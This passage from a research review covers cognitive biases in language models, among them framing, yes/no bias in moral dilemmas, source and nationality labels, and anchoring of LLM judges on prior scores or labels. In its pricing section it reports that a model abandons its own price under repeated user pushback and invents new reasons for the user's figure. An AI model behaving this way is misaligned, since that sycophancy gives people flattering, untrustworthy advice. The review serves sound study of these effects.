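| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 0.11 | −0.14 |

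The failure wording raised the risk score at every level, but about five times as much when success was unlikely as when it was likely. One possible explanation is the size of the number in the prompt. The failure wording states an 80 per cent chance of failure when the chance of success is 20 per cent, but only a 20 per cent chance of failure when the chance of success is 80 per cent. The confidence scores partly fit this explanation, because models were more confident after the wording with the larger number at three of the four levels, though at 60 per cent they were more confident after the wording with the smaller number. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the prospects it describes, because the two always change together.

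The models could have inferred that a user who mentions failure is worried, since the prompts are in the first person and don't explain the choice of wording. Two reviewers checked that each pair described the same decision and added no other evaluative hints, but such a check can't remove what the choice of wording itself suggests. Still, the inference doesn't readily explain the pattern in the table. A user who mentions a 20 per cent chance of failure seems at least as worried as one who mentions an 80 per cent chance, yet the first wording raised the risk score far less. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when a prompt leaves out the user's preferences. They also point out that a model can be consistent and still give bad advice.

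Each scenario has one proposal and no sure alternative, so the design is closer to attribute framing than to the 600-lives problem, although the study calls it gain-loss framing. The shift is also in the direction that attribute framing usually produces in people. Nobody tested the same scenarios on human participants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 32 per cent.

### Yes-no questions about moral dilemmas

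In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the question stayed the same, so any general tendency to answer "no" would have affected both versions and largely cancelled out. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, changed the question itself. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers prompted the models either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would.

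In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, and did so more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. A question such as "Should I report her?" cannot distinguish it from a preference for the word "no", because answering "no" also means doing nothing.

Reversing the question separates a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". In an invented example, a model answers "no" to "Should I report her?" in 80 per cent of runs and "no" to "Should I keep this to myself?" in 50 per cent. It therefore recommends silence 80 per cent of the time under the first wording and 50 per cent under the second. The average, 65 per cent, indicates a preference for inaction. The 30-point gap comes from the wording and would be zero for a model with no preference between "yes" and "no".

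In the second study, which Cheung and colleagues preregistered and ran with 490 people, the models again showed an omission bias. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing influenced the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. The human participants had no tendency to answer "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in the models when the dilemmas were more naturalistic, while people showed neither.

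People are often reluctant to act in moral dilemmas, so the models' stronger reluctance could be an exaggerated copy of human judgement. People don't share the models' preference for the word "no", so that bias needs another explanation. It would make a model more likely to advise against reporting a colleague when a user asks whether to report them, and against keeping quiet when a user asks whether to keep quiet. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

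The labels on the options can also affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". These pairs of labels are clearly equivalent, since neither hints at which case is right. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold, because biases in how the prompts presented the options distorted them. A yes-no result obtained with a single layout could be distorted in the same way.

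### Defaults that carry no information

Jhang's Experiment E removes the implied recommendation from a default by telling the model that the default was selected at random. For each of 32 everyday decisions between two options, the model estimates the probability that one of them, the target, is better for the person in the story. In one condition, an option is labeled as the status quo, and in another, an option is already filled in. In both, the model is told that this was done at random. In a third condition, an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends an option. Switching is free in all three conditions.

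For each condition, the effect is the model's estimate when the cue is on the target minus its estimate when the cue is on the other option. If the estimate is 75 per cent when the adviser recommends the target and 25 per cent when the adviser recommends the other option, the effect is 50 percentage points. The table gives Jhang's results for single answers, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Random status-quo label | Random default | Informed adviser |
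|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 49.8 (48.3 to 51.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 (50.0 to 55.9) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 65.7 (59.7 to 71.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 71.9 (62.8 to 80.2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 (42.1 to 57.4) |
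| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 (51.0 to 77.3) |

The adviser's effect is large, but it isn't necessarily a bias. A judge who starts at even odds and believes the adviser is right with probability r will answer r or 1 − r, depending on the recommendation. The effect is the difference between these answers, 2r − 1. An effect of 50 points therefore corresponds to an adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time, and an effect of 72 points to one who is right 86 per cent of the time. Either seems a fair level of trust in an independent adviser who has studied the case.

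None of the preregistered tests on the label or the default gave a significant result. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with an effect that matters. The estimate for the random default in gpt-oss-120b is 1.5 points, and its interval contains both zero and 5, which Jhang set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is more informative because it excludes an average effect of 5 points in either direction. A formal claim of absence needs an equivalence test, in which the researcher sets limits beforehand and checks that the whole interval lies between them. Jhang states that the results do not establish equivalence.

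For each of the 32 decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings gave the same probability whichever option was the default. Their intervals run from zero to zero because they were calculated by resampling these 32 shifts, all of which were zero. The intervals therefore don't show that defaults never have an effect, and a default could still shift up to about 9 per cent of similar decisions.

An average effect near zero can also result from large shifts in opposite directions. The width of Qwen3-8B's interval for the status-quo label implies that the label's effect had a standard deviation of more than 20 points across decisions. Much of this may be random variation, as in the anchoring tests, but the model's near-zero average doesn't show that its answers were stable.

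The response scale also limits the conclusion. Without any cue, GPT-6.1 Sol's average estimate was 51 per cent. A model with no reason to favour either option can report a probability near 50 per cent, but if it had to choose, it might pick the default. The result also applies only to defaults that the prompt declares random, and real forms rarely say that their defaults are random.

### Do models follow the human pattern?

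The broadest evidence that they do comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tests 20 older models on managerial decisions. The average framing score was 0.41, where a positive score means that answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a two-point drop on a seven-point scale scores 0.40 from 5 to 3 but 0.29 from 7 to 5. The average supports the direction of the effect, but it isn't a share of the scale and can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' 32 per cent.

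People tend to stay with the current option, but the same models, on average, strongly favored change. Jhang points to experiments by Horton and colleagues in which models given different prompts favored the status quo. When the labels were explicitly random, the average preference in Jhang's own experiments was close to zero. Differences in what the prompts imply about the merit of the current option could explain all three results. A prompt that asks a manager whether to keep the current plan may suggest that the plan needs replacing, whereas other prompts may suggest that somebody chose it for good reason.

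Moral dilemmas complicate this further, because the models leaned towards inaction in them, which often leaves things as they are. A model that favours a new plan in a business case but inaction in a moral one has no general attitude to change that researchers can compare with the human one. Framing effects don't always match the human pattern either, as Kraishan found one in the reverse direction. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that many models, as people usually do, become more cautious when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the equivalent chance of success. It does not justify using a human bias to predict how a model will respond to a different kind of rewording.

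## Does naming the source of a text or figure change a model's judgement?

In source framing, researchers keep a text the same and change only the name attached to it. They compare the results with a blind condition, in which the prompt names no source.

Some sources are more reliable than others, so it was reasonable for the models in Jhang's study to give more weight to a reference work than to a random-number generator, and to an informed adviser than to a random default. But an author's nationality shouldn't change how a model judges a paragraph about face masks, because it doesn't affect whether the paragraph is right.

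### Ten labels for the same 4,800 statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Deepseek Reasoner (R1) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first asked each model 50 times for the right position to hold on each of 24 contested topics, ranging from pandemic policy and health care to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. This produced 4,800 statements, each a short paragraph.

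Each model then rated all the statements, including its own, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt didn't identify the author. In the others, it said that the author was a person, a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. The model rated its agreement from 0 to 1, then gave a very short explanation. Four raters, 4,800 statements and ten conditions make 192,000 ratings. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025, according to the University of Zurich press release *LLM judgement*. The figures below are from the May 2025 preprint.

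In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of rater and writer, and mostly around 95. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular view that American models are "woke" and Chinese models "pro-Chinese". But they had asked each model for the position it thought right, so the statements were probably mild enough for most models to accept. The clearest exception to the high agreement was on Taiwan's sovereignty, where Deepseek Reasoner's blind agreement averaged 56 per cent with Grok 2's statements, compared with 92 per cent with its own.

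### "A person from China"

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered average agreement in all four models. Deepseek Reasoner had the largest fall, 6.18 percentage points from the blind condition. These figures are in percentage points because Germani and Spitale calculate them by subtracting one average from the other.

Most of the drop in agreement came from geopolitical topics. Across the three topics on politics and international relations, the label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine. On Gaza, its agreement rose by 1.2 points when the author was Chinese and fell by 1.5 when the author was American. Mistral showed the same pattern, with a rise of 0.9 and a fall of 1.8.

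Germani and Spitale show the average for Taiwan only in a chart, but it follows from the other figures. Each topic has the same number of statements, so the average for the group is the average of its three topics:

Taiwan = 3 × (−24.43) − (−23.19) − 1.17 = −51.3 points

Two of the 24 topics, Taiwan and Ukraine, therefore account for (51.3 + 23.2) ÷ 24 = 3.1 of the 6.18 points that Deepseek Reasoner lost overall, or half of the loss.

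Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with one statement about Taiwan fell from 85 per cent to 0 when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". The statement, written by Grok 2, argued that Taiwan should be recognised as a sovereign state on the basis of democratic values and self-determination. When the author was "a person", Deepseek Reasoner praised the argument's coherence, though it added that the text overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. Its stated reason for the 0 was that the text conflicts with the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, which a Chinese person would be expected to support.

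Other ratings fell nearly as far. Agreement with a defence of media freedom dropped from 95 to 20 per cent, and agreement with a pro-Ukrainian statement that Deepseek Reasoner had written itself dropped from 95 to 15. Germani and Spitale picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often ratings fall this far. If such large falls are typical, though, the averages describe few individual ratings well. If a quarter of the ratings fell from 95 to 0 and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by 24 points.

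### Prejudice, expectation or a different question

The results don't fit well with the simplest explanation, which is that the model is prejudiced and gives less credit to whatever a Chinese person says. The label had no visible effect on the environmental topics, or on Deepseek Reasoner's ratings for health misinformation and social media regulation. Within the geopolitical topics, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell furthest for statements that Grok 2 had written, so the content mattered as well as the label. An American label also lowered agreement on one subject. Grok 2 gave 95 per cent to a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded health care when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the ground that it didn't match the American system.

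Alternatively, the model may mark down a text that differs from what it predicts a Chinese author would say. A mismatch could suggest that the author is insincere or that the label is false. The label may also change the question the model answers. When prompted to rate its agreement with a text by a Chinese person, the model may rate how well the text fits the Chinese position instead of whether the text is right.

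Germani and Spitale favour an explanation close to this last one. They argue that the models infer a view from the author's country and then judge the text against it, which they call a procedural shortcut rather than xenophobia. They add that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, may have rewarded models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects.

The models' explanations don't establish whether the mismatch made the text suspect or the models had adopted Beijing's position as their standard. The prompt asks for the number first, so an explanation may only justify a rating the model has already given. Deepseek Reasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning referred to what a Chinese person should be expected to think, but either cause could have led it to write this.

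Two further conditions would distinguish between the three accounts. One would use statements that support Beijing's position. The other would keep the pro-independence statements but ask for the model's own judgement of whether their claims are correct, without telling it to ignore the author. The table shows what each account predicts when the label changes from "a person" to "a person from China".

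| Account | Statement supports Beijing's position | Statement supports independence, clearer question |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice against the nationality | Agreement falls | Agreement falls |
| Penalty for an unexpected view | No fall | Agreement falls |
| Changed question | Agreement rises | No fall |

Little in the original design could serve as the first of these conditions, because nobody asked the models to argue for positions they didn't hold. The Gaza result is a weak substitute. If the statements were closer to China's official position on the war than to America's, the expectation and changed-question accounts would both predict the pattern, while a uniform prejudice would not. But the shifts were only about a point.

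A smaller prejudice could still exist alongside either mechanism. Outside the geopolitical group, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by an average of 3.6 points ((8 × 6.18 − 24.43) ÷ 7), and all four models rated statements on pandemic policy and public health lower when they carried the Chinese label. Whichever account is right, a moderation system built on such a model would penalise Chinese writers who disagree with their government. But a clearer question would help only if the label had changed which question the model was answering.

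The ratings also have a ceiling. A statement with 95 per cent agreement can lose 95 points but gain only 5, so the experiment could detect large penalties but not large bonuses. Models wrote all the statements, and the 50 that each model wrote on a given topic were probably similar, so the very small p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The four models date from November 2024 to January 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

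### Labels that name a model as the author

Germani and Spitale found much smaller effects when they told the raters that an unspecified language model had written the text. Agreement fell by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in these three models. Both labels raised agreement in o3-mini, by 0.60 points for a language model and 0.67 for a person.

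When Germani and Spitale told a model that it had written the text itself, its average agreement with the text fell, except in o3-mini, where it rose slightly. Agreement also fell when another model was the real author. On some topics, however, naming the model itself as the source raised agreement. For statements about the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3 per cent when the label named Mistral and between 94.5 and 94.8 per cent when it named one of the other three models.

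These labels also gave the model's country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the self-label was also a Chinese label. In one case, Deepseek Reasoner gave 50 per cent to a pro-independence statement in the blind condition and, again citing the One-China policy, gave 0 to a similar statement attributed to itself. The model's name, the country or the differences between the two statements could have caused the lower score. Labelling the statement only "you wrote this" would remove the country as a possible cause.

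Results differ when models judge the quality of a text rather than their agreement with it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), identical selections scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on each of four dimensions when the label named the judge itself as the author. Who had actually written them made no significant difference. This is the reverse of what Germani and Spitale usually found, so a claim that models favour "their own" work needs to specify the task and the wording of the label.

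*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a far larger effect of human authorship. Fourteen models chose between literary passages, and their choices shifted by 25.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 24.1 to 27.6) when AI-written passages carried a human label instead of the correct one. In 5,846 cases, the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels, and sometimes praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. The response format may explain part of the gap between this result and the effect of less than one point, since a slight preference for human authors can decide a close choice but would hardly change a rating.

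### A surname in a filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested more recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). He asked them to mark the quality of the writing out of 10 in four of his own unpublished texts, including a piece on junior chess in Wales and a model answer to an economics question. Only the filename in the prompt varied, naming Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no author. Each model marked each text under each filename 152 times, giving 10,944 marks. The marks ran from 2.5 to 6.8, which avoids the ceiling in Germani and Spitale's ratings.

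Claude and Gemini scored Chen's texts 0.05 points lower than Sergey's, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored them no differently. Compared with a human name or no name, a filename that named a language model lowered the mark by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude. The judges did not consistently favour their own family of models.

The average effects were small, but some individual texts showed larger ones. Gemini marked the economics answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but marked a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude marked the economics answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but marked the book extract 0.56 points lower. Popov's standard errors count every repeated mark separately. If each text counts once, Gemini's average difference between Chen and Sergey is −0.05 with a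 standard error of about 0.12, which is no evidence of a general penalty. In a second study, on 90 texts by language models, Popov again found that the effect of a label depended on the text. He also found some preference among judges for their own work.

The effect of naming an author also depended on how the text reached the model. Through the service Popov used for the main experiment, Claude gave the economics answer 3.56 when no author was named and 4.25 when Claude was named as the author. In a different software setup, with the text still in the prompt, the marks were 5.57 and 5.58. When the text was uploaded as a file, the Claude label lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

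This is a cleaner test of prejudice than the Chinese-nationality one, because nobody expects a person called Chen to hold a particular view on junior chess. It gives no sign of a large, general prejudice in these three models. But a surname isn't a nationality, so the test isn't a replication of the nationality result, and it can't show whether the models would still reject a pro-independence statement from a Chinese author.

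### A price from an intern or from McKinsey

In the 2026 working paper *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt, given its unit cost ($12), the target margin and the prices of competing products. Without any suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

In the main experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef added a sentence saying that somebody had suggested a particular price. They varied the source and the price, and ran each combination 300 times. The table shows how far the average recommendation moved, in dollars, when the suggested price was about 20 per cent below or above the model's usual price.

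| Source of the suggestion | Claude, $52 suggested | Claude, $78 suggested | GPT, $47 suggested | GPT, $70 suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intern | −2.66 | +5.17 | −0.66 | +11.41 |
| A language model | −3.64 | +4.58 | −4.03 | +11.41 |
| A colleague | −4.80 | +5.91 | −3.13 | +11.77 |
| The user's manager | −5.54 | +6.76 | −6.71 | +11.28 |
| A consulting firm | −6.53 | +5.48 | −3.33 | +10.67 |
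| "A previous analysis" | −6.59 | +8.53 | −6.14 | +12.31 |
| McKinsey | −7.92 | +8.46 | −7.60 | +11.07 |

Claude's average started $11.71 above the $52 suggestion. It moved 23 per cent of the way towards that figure when the suggestion came from the intern, and 68 per cent when it came from McKinsey, the management consultancy. Giving more weight to a better source is not a bias in itself, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef call this pattern confirmation bias. The T-shirt has no correct price, so it is impossible to say whether 68 per cent is too much. Both models also gave little weight to absurd figures. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average by about 50 cents and GPT's by $5.55.

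GPT's behaviour is harder to defend. It moved at least 80 per cent of the way to $70 whoever had suggested it, giving an intern's opinion about as much weight as McKinsey's. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source affects GPT's answers mainly when the suggestion matches its usual price, but at $47 the source made a difference of almost $7, more than it did for Claude. When an intern suggested $58, GPT's average rose by $6.07 to about $63, well above the suggestion. That rise was not deference to the intern, and the experiment doesn't explain it.

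The results cover one product and two models. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. It showed little systematic response to either the price or the source.

### "Are you sure?"

In another version, the model first gave its own price. The user then replied "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the sentence giving the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more assertively each time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the suggested price exactly.

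| Suggested price | Suggestion in the first prompt | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $52 | 23.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude, $78 | 14.8 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude, $100 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 99.3 |
| Claude, $160 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude, $10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT, $47 | 4.9 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| GPT, $70 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT, $90 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
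| GPT, $160 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Exact matches understate the influence of the first prompt on GPT. When that prompt suggested $70, 85 per cent of its answers came within $2.)

Claude's answers are difficult to explain as a reasonable use of evidence, because the same sentence from the same source moved them part of the way to the suggested price when it came first and all the way when it came as a challenge. The source hardly mattered at $52, where 99 per cent of answers matched an intern's suggestion after one challenge. It still mattered at $100, where Claude adopted the intern's price in 43 per cent of conversations and McKinsey's in 79 per cent. GPT was more selective, adopting $47 after one challenge in 4 per cent of conversations when an intern suggested it and in 63 per cent when McKinsey did.

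Claude also changed its reasons when it changed its price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 for a T-shirt, calling this a competitive price for a premium basic. After the user said that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended $160, reclassified the T-shirt as a luxury product and warned that $48 could make a distinctive product look ordinary. A manager who saw only the second answer could not tell that the figure came from an intern.

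Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the change to timing and to the question "Are you sure?", but their follow-up message also supplied a new figure, named a source and implied that the user wanted a different answer. Asking "Are you sure?" without a figure would show whether doubt alone makes the model change its answer. Giving the suggested figure in the second message without expressing doubt would show whether timing matters by itself.

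## Do earlier scores and unrelated details in the prompt affect a model's judgement?

In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing conversations, a user typed the competing figure, but automated systems can pass an earlier figure to the model without anyone typing it.

### How earlier scores reach a judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or classifies texts. Many judges work inside a revision loop, in which one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and a draft below the pass mark goes back for rewriting. If the software stores the score with the draft, the judge of the next version sees the previous version's score. In a system with several stages, a later model may receive an earlier classifier's label. A model that grades its own work over several turns has its old scores in the conversation. The people who run these systems often assume that each verdict is independent of earlier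 ones.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested that assumption. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and 4 was the pass mark. The answers never changed, but the prompt came in three versions:

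- no metadata, only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria
- a notice that the answer was a revision
- a revision notice with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4

The prior scores were always below the pass mark because an accepted answer doesn't return to a revision loop. Eight models judged the 20 answers in three versions at four temperatures, 100 times each. Of these 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the third version with the first.

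| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
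| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two only just. The intervals come from resampling the 20 tasks, not the individual calls. Claude's is by far the widest, which means the metadata lowered the scores of some texts much more than others. Average scores fell by only 0.05 points in code review, but by between 0.28 and 0.34 points in the other three kinds of task. Temperature made no consistent difference. The effect was negligible in the two larger Llama models, and their changes in acceptance were indistinguishable from zero.

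Even a shift of 0.7 on a 5-point scale can matter in a revision loop, because a draft is revised until its score reaches the pass mark. Suppose a judge would pass 80 per cent of revised drafts. If that rate falls by 22 percentage points, to 58 per cent, the average number of rounds before a draft passes rises from 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 to 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72, with no change in the quality of the drafts.

### Was it the number?

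The third version of the prompt labels the answer a revision and adds an attempt number and a score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues attribute the total shift to the whole block of metadata. Comparing the third version with the second doesn't isolate the score's effect either, because the attempt number and the layout also change. They say that isolating it would require a matched block containing an irrelevant number.

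The absence of high prior scores is just as important. Every prior score indicated that an earlier attempt had failed, so the table could reflect either a judge that marks down anything with a record of failure or one whose scores move towards the number it sees. Prior scores of, say, 4.8 would separate the two, since only the second judge would become more generous.

The lower scores could also come from random error, if the extra text made the judges less consistent. Many answers scored close to 5 without metadata, and random error near the top of a scale mostly lowers the average. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the limit at the top of the scale doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

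Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities for one piece of creative writing to test whether the value of the prior score mattered. The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full block. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to nearly 0, and the probability that it began with a 4 rose from 0.07 to nearly 1. Raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 hardly changed these probabilities. They call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the block shifts the score and the number inside it has little further effect.

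That evidence is weaker than it seems. GPT-4.1's mean score of 4.36 implies that it was writing decimals, but the probe tracked only the digits 3, 4 and 5. When the model is certain to write 4 as the first digit, the probe can't distinguish a score of 4.2 from one of 4.6.

A second text points the other way. Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on a summary, as the baseline for a test of warnings and step-by-step instructions. The summary scored 4.245 without metadata and 3.817 on average with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Here each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.267, which amounts to an anchoring index of 0.27. Ordinary anchoring with that weight, towards an average prior score of 2.475, would predict

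4.245 − 0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) = 3.77

The observed 3.82 is close to this. For the summary, the value of the number can therefore account for nearly the whole shift without a threshold. Two texts are too few to show which pattern is typical of GPT-4.1. In the same probe on three Llama models, the smallest partly reproduced the threshold pattern. The other two barely responded to the block at all, so their lack of response to the number inside it is not evidence of a threshold.

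### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues then studied 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each item into one of three classes. The original classifier, a Llama-3-8B model, had agreed with the human labels on 219 items and disagreed on the other 222.

GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 items that the classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 48 of them (21.6 per cent) when the prompt contained no metadata, and 25 (11.3 per cent) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. Including the label therefore reduced the number of corrections by 48 per cent. The revision notice alone did not reduce corrections, as GPT-4.1 corrected 23.0 per cent of the items when it was given only the notice.

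The researchers gave each of the other 219 items a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these items correctly without metadata, but it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of them (10.18 per cent). Its accuracy on all 219 items fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent.

Both tests used only wrong labels, so they measure the harm done by wrong labels but not the benefit of correct ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate of both. In the first group, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the classifier on 76 items when it couldn't see the label, and seeing the label reduced that number by 35, or 46 per cent. If correct labels had the same effect on the 52 items that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the second group, they would fix about 24, against the 23 corrections lost in the first, so overall accuracy would hardly change. But GPT-4.1 would catch only half as many of the classifier's mistakes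 as it does without seeing the labels, and catching those mistakes is presumably the purpose of a second check.

### Scores that belong to other texts

To save money, people often ask a model to judge many items in one prompt. The model then judges each item after reading all the others and its own earlier verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade the same 2,000 items per task, both one at a time and in random batches of 25. Moving the items to different random batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers, while renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed 4 to 8 per cent. In four larger models, a new batch changed 6 to 15 per cent. Star ratings of reviews, an easier task, were much more stable, with only 3 to 4 per cent changing.

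A standard accuracy check would miss most of this, because agreement with human labels barely moved. Some items went up, others went down, and the changes largely cancelled. Decisions are also more sensitive than scores. Xie and Alanwar use a simple model in which an item passes when its underlying score exceeds a threshold. They show that the share of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance that the batch contributes. With the threshold at the median, 4.5 per cent of decisions change when the batch accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in scores, and 14.4 per cent change when it accounts for 10 per cent.

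They also edited the model's output halfway through. When they replaced its earlier verdicts with those from another batch but left the texts unchanged, 7 to 23 per cent of decisions changed. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Earlier verdicts therefore influence later ones even when they concern different texts.

Earlier material can also shift a model's judgement through contrast rather than anchoring. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) has a model rate the same moderately relevant documents after a series of either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. Xie and Alanwar report that experiments of this type find contrast effects, meaning that a document is rated lower after highly relevant ones, whereas anchoring would raise its rating. Scores for different qualities of a single essay can also reflect a common impression. *LLM Judges as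 Raters* (2026) found this effect when the model gave all the scores in one call, and scoring each quality in its own call halved it.

### Irrelevant sentences in reasoning problems

Early research on irrelevant details used school arithmetic problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as somebody's shoe size. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95 to 72 per cent. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Solving every version is a very strict test, because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample, and a model with an independent 95 per cent chance on each would get all 40 right only 13 per cent of the time.

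One of their examples shows why a loss of accuracy isn't the same as anchoring. Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. With an added sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, three prompting methods gave $96, $960 and $192. The $960 comes from including the irrelevant 10 in the calculation (8 × 10 × 12). Anchoring would have moved the answers towards 10, but all three are further from 10 than the correct answer is.

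The size of the irrelevant number made little difference in these experiments. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 70 per cent when the number was similar in size to those in the problem and 75 per cent when it was not. The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered more. Accuracy was 63 per cent when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 81 per cent when it was not. A model that has to choose which numbers to use is more likely to pick a wrong one if it seems related to the problem.

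Newer models differ widely in how much unrelated details affect them. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight model configurations on logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". They added rules that share terms with a problem but can't change any of the answers. Each figure below is based on 576 problems.

| Model | Accuracy, no added rules (%) | Accuracy, 20 added rules (%) |
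|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
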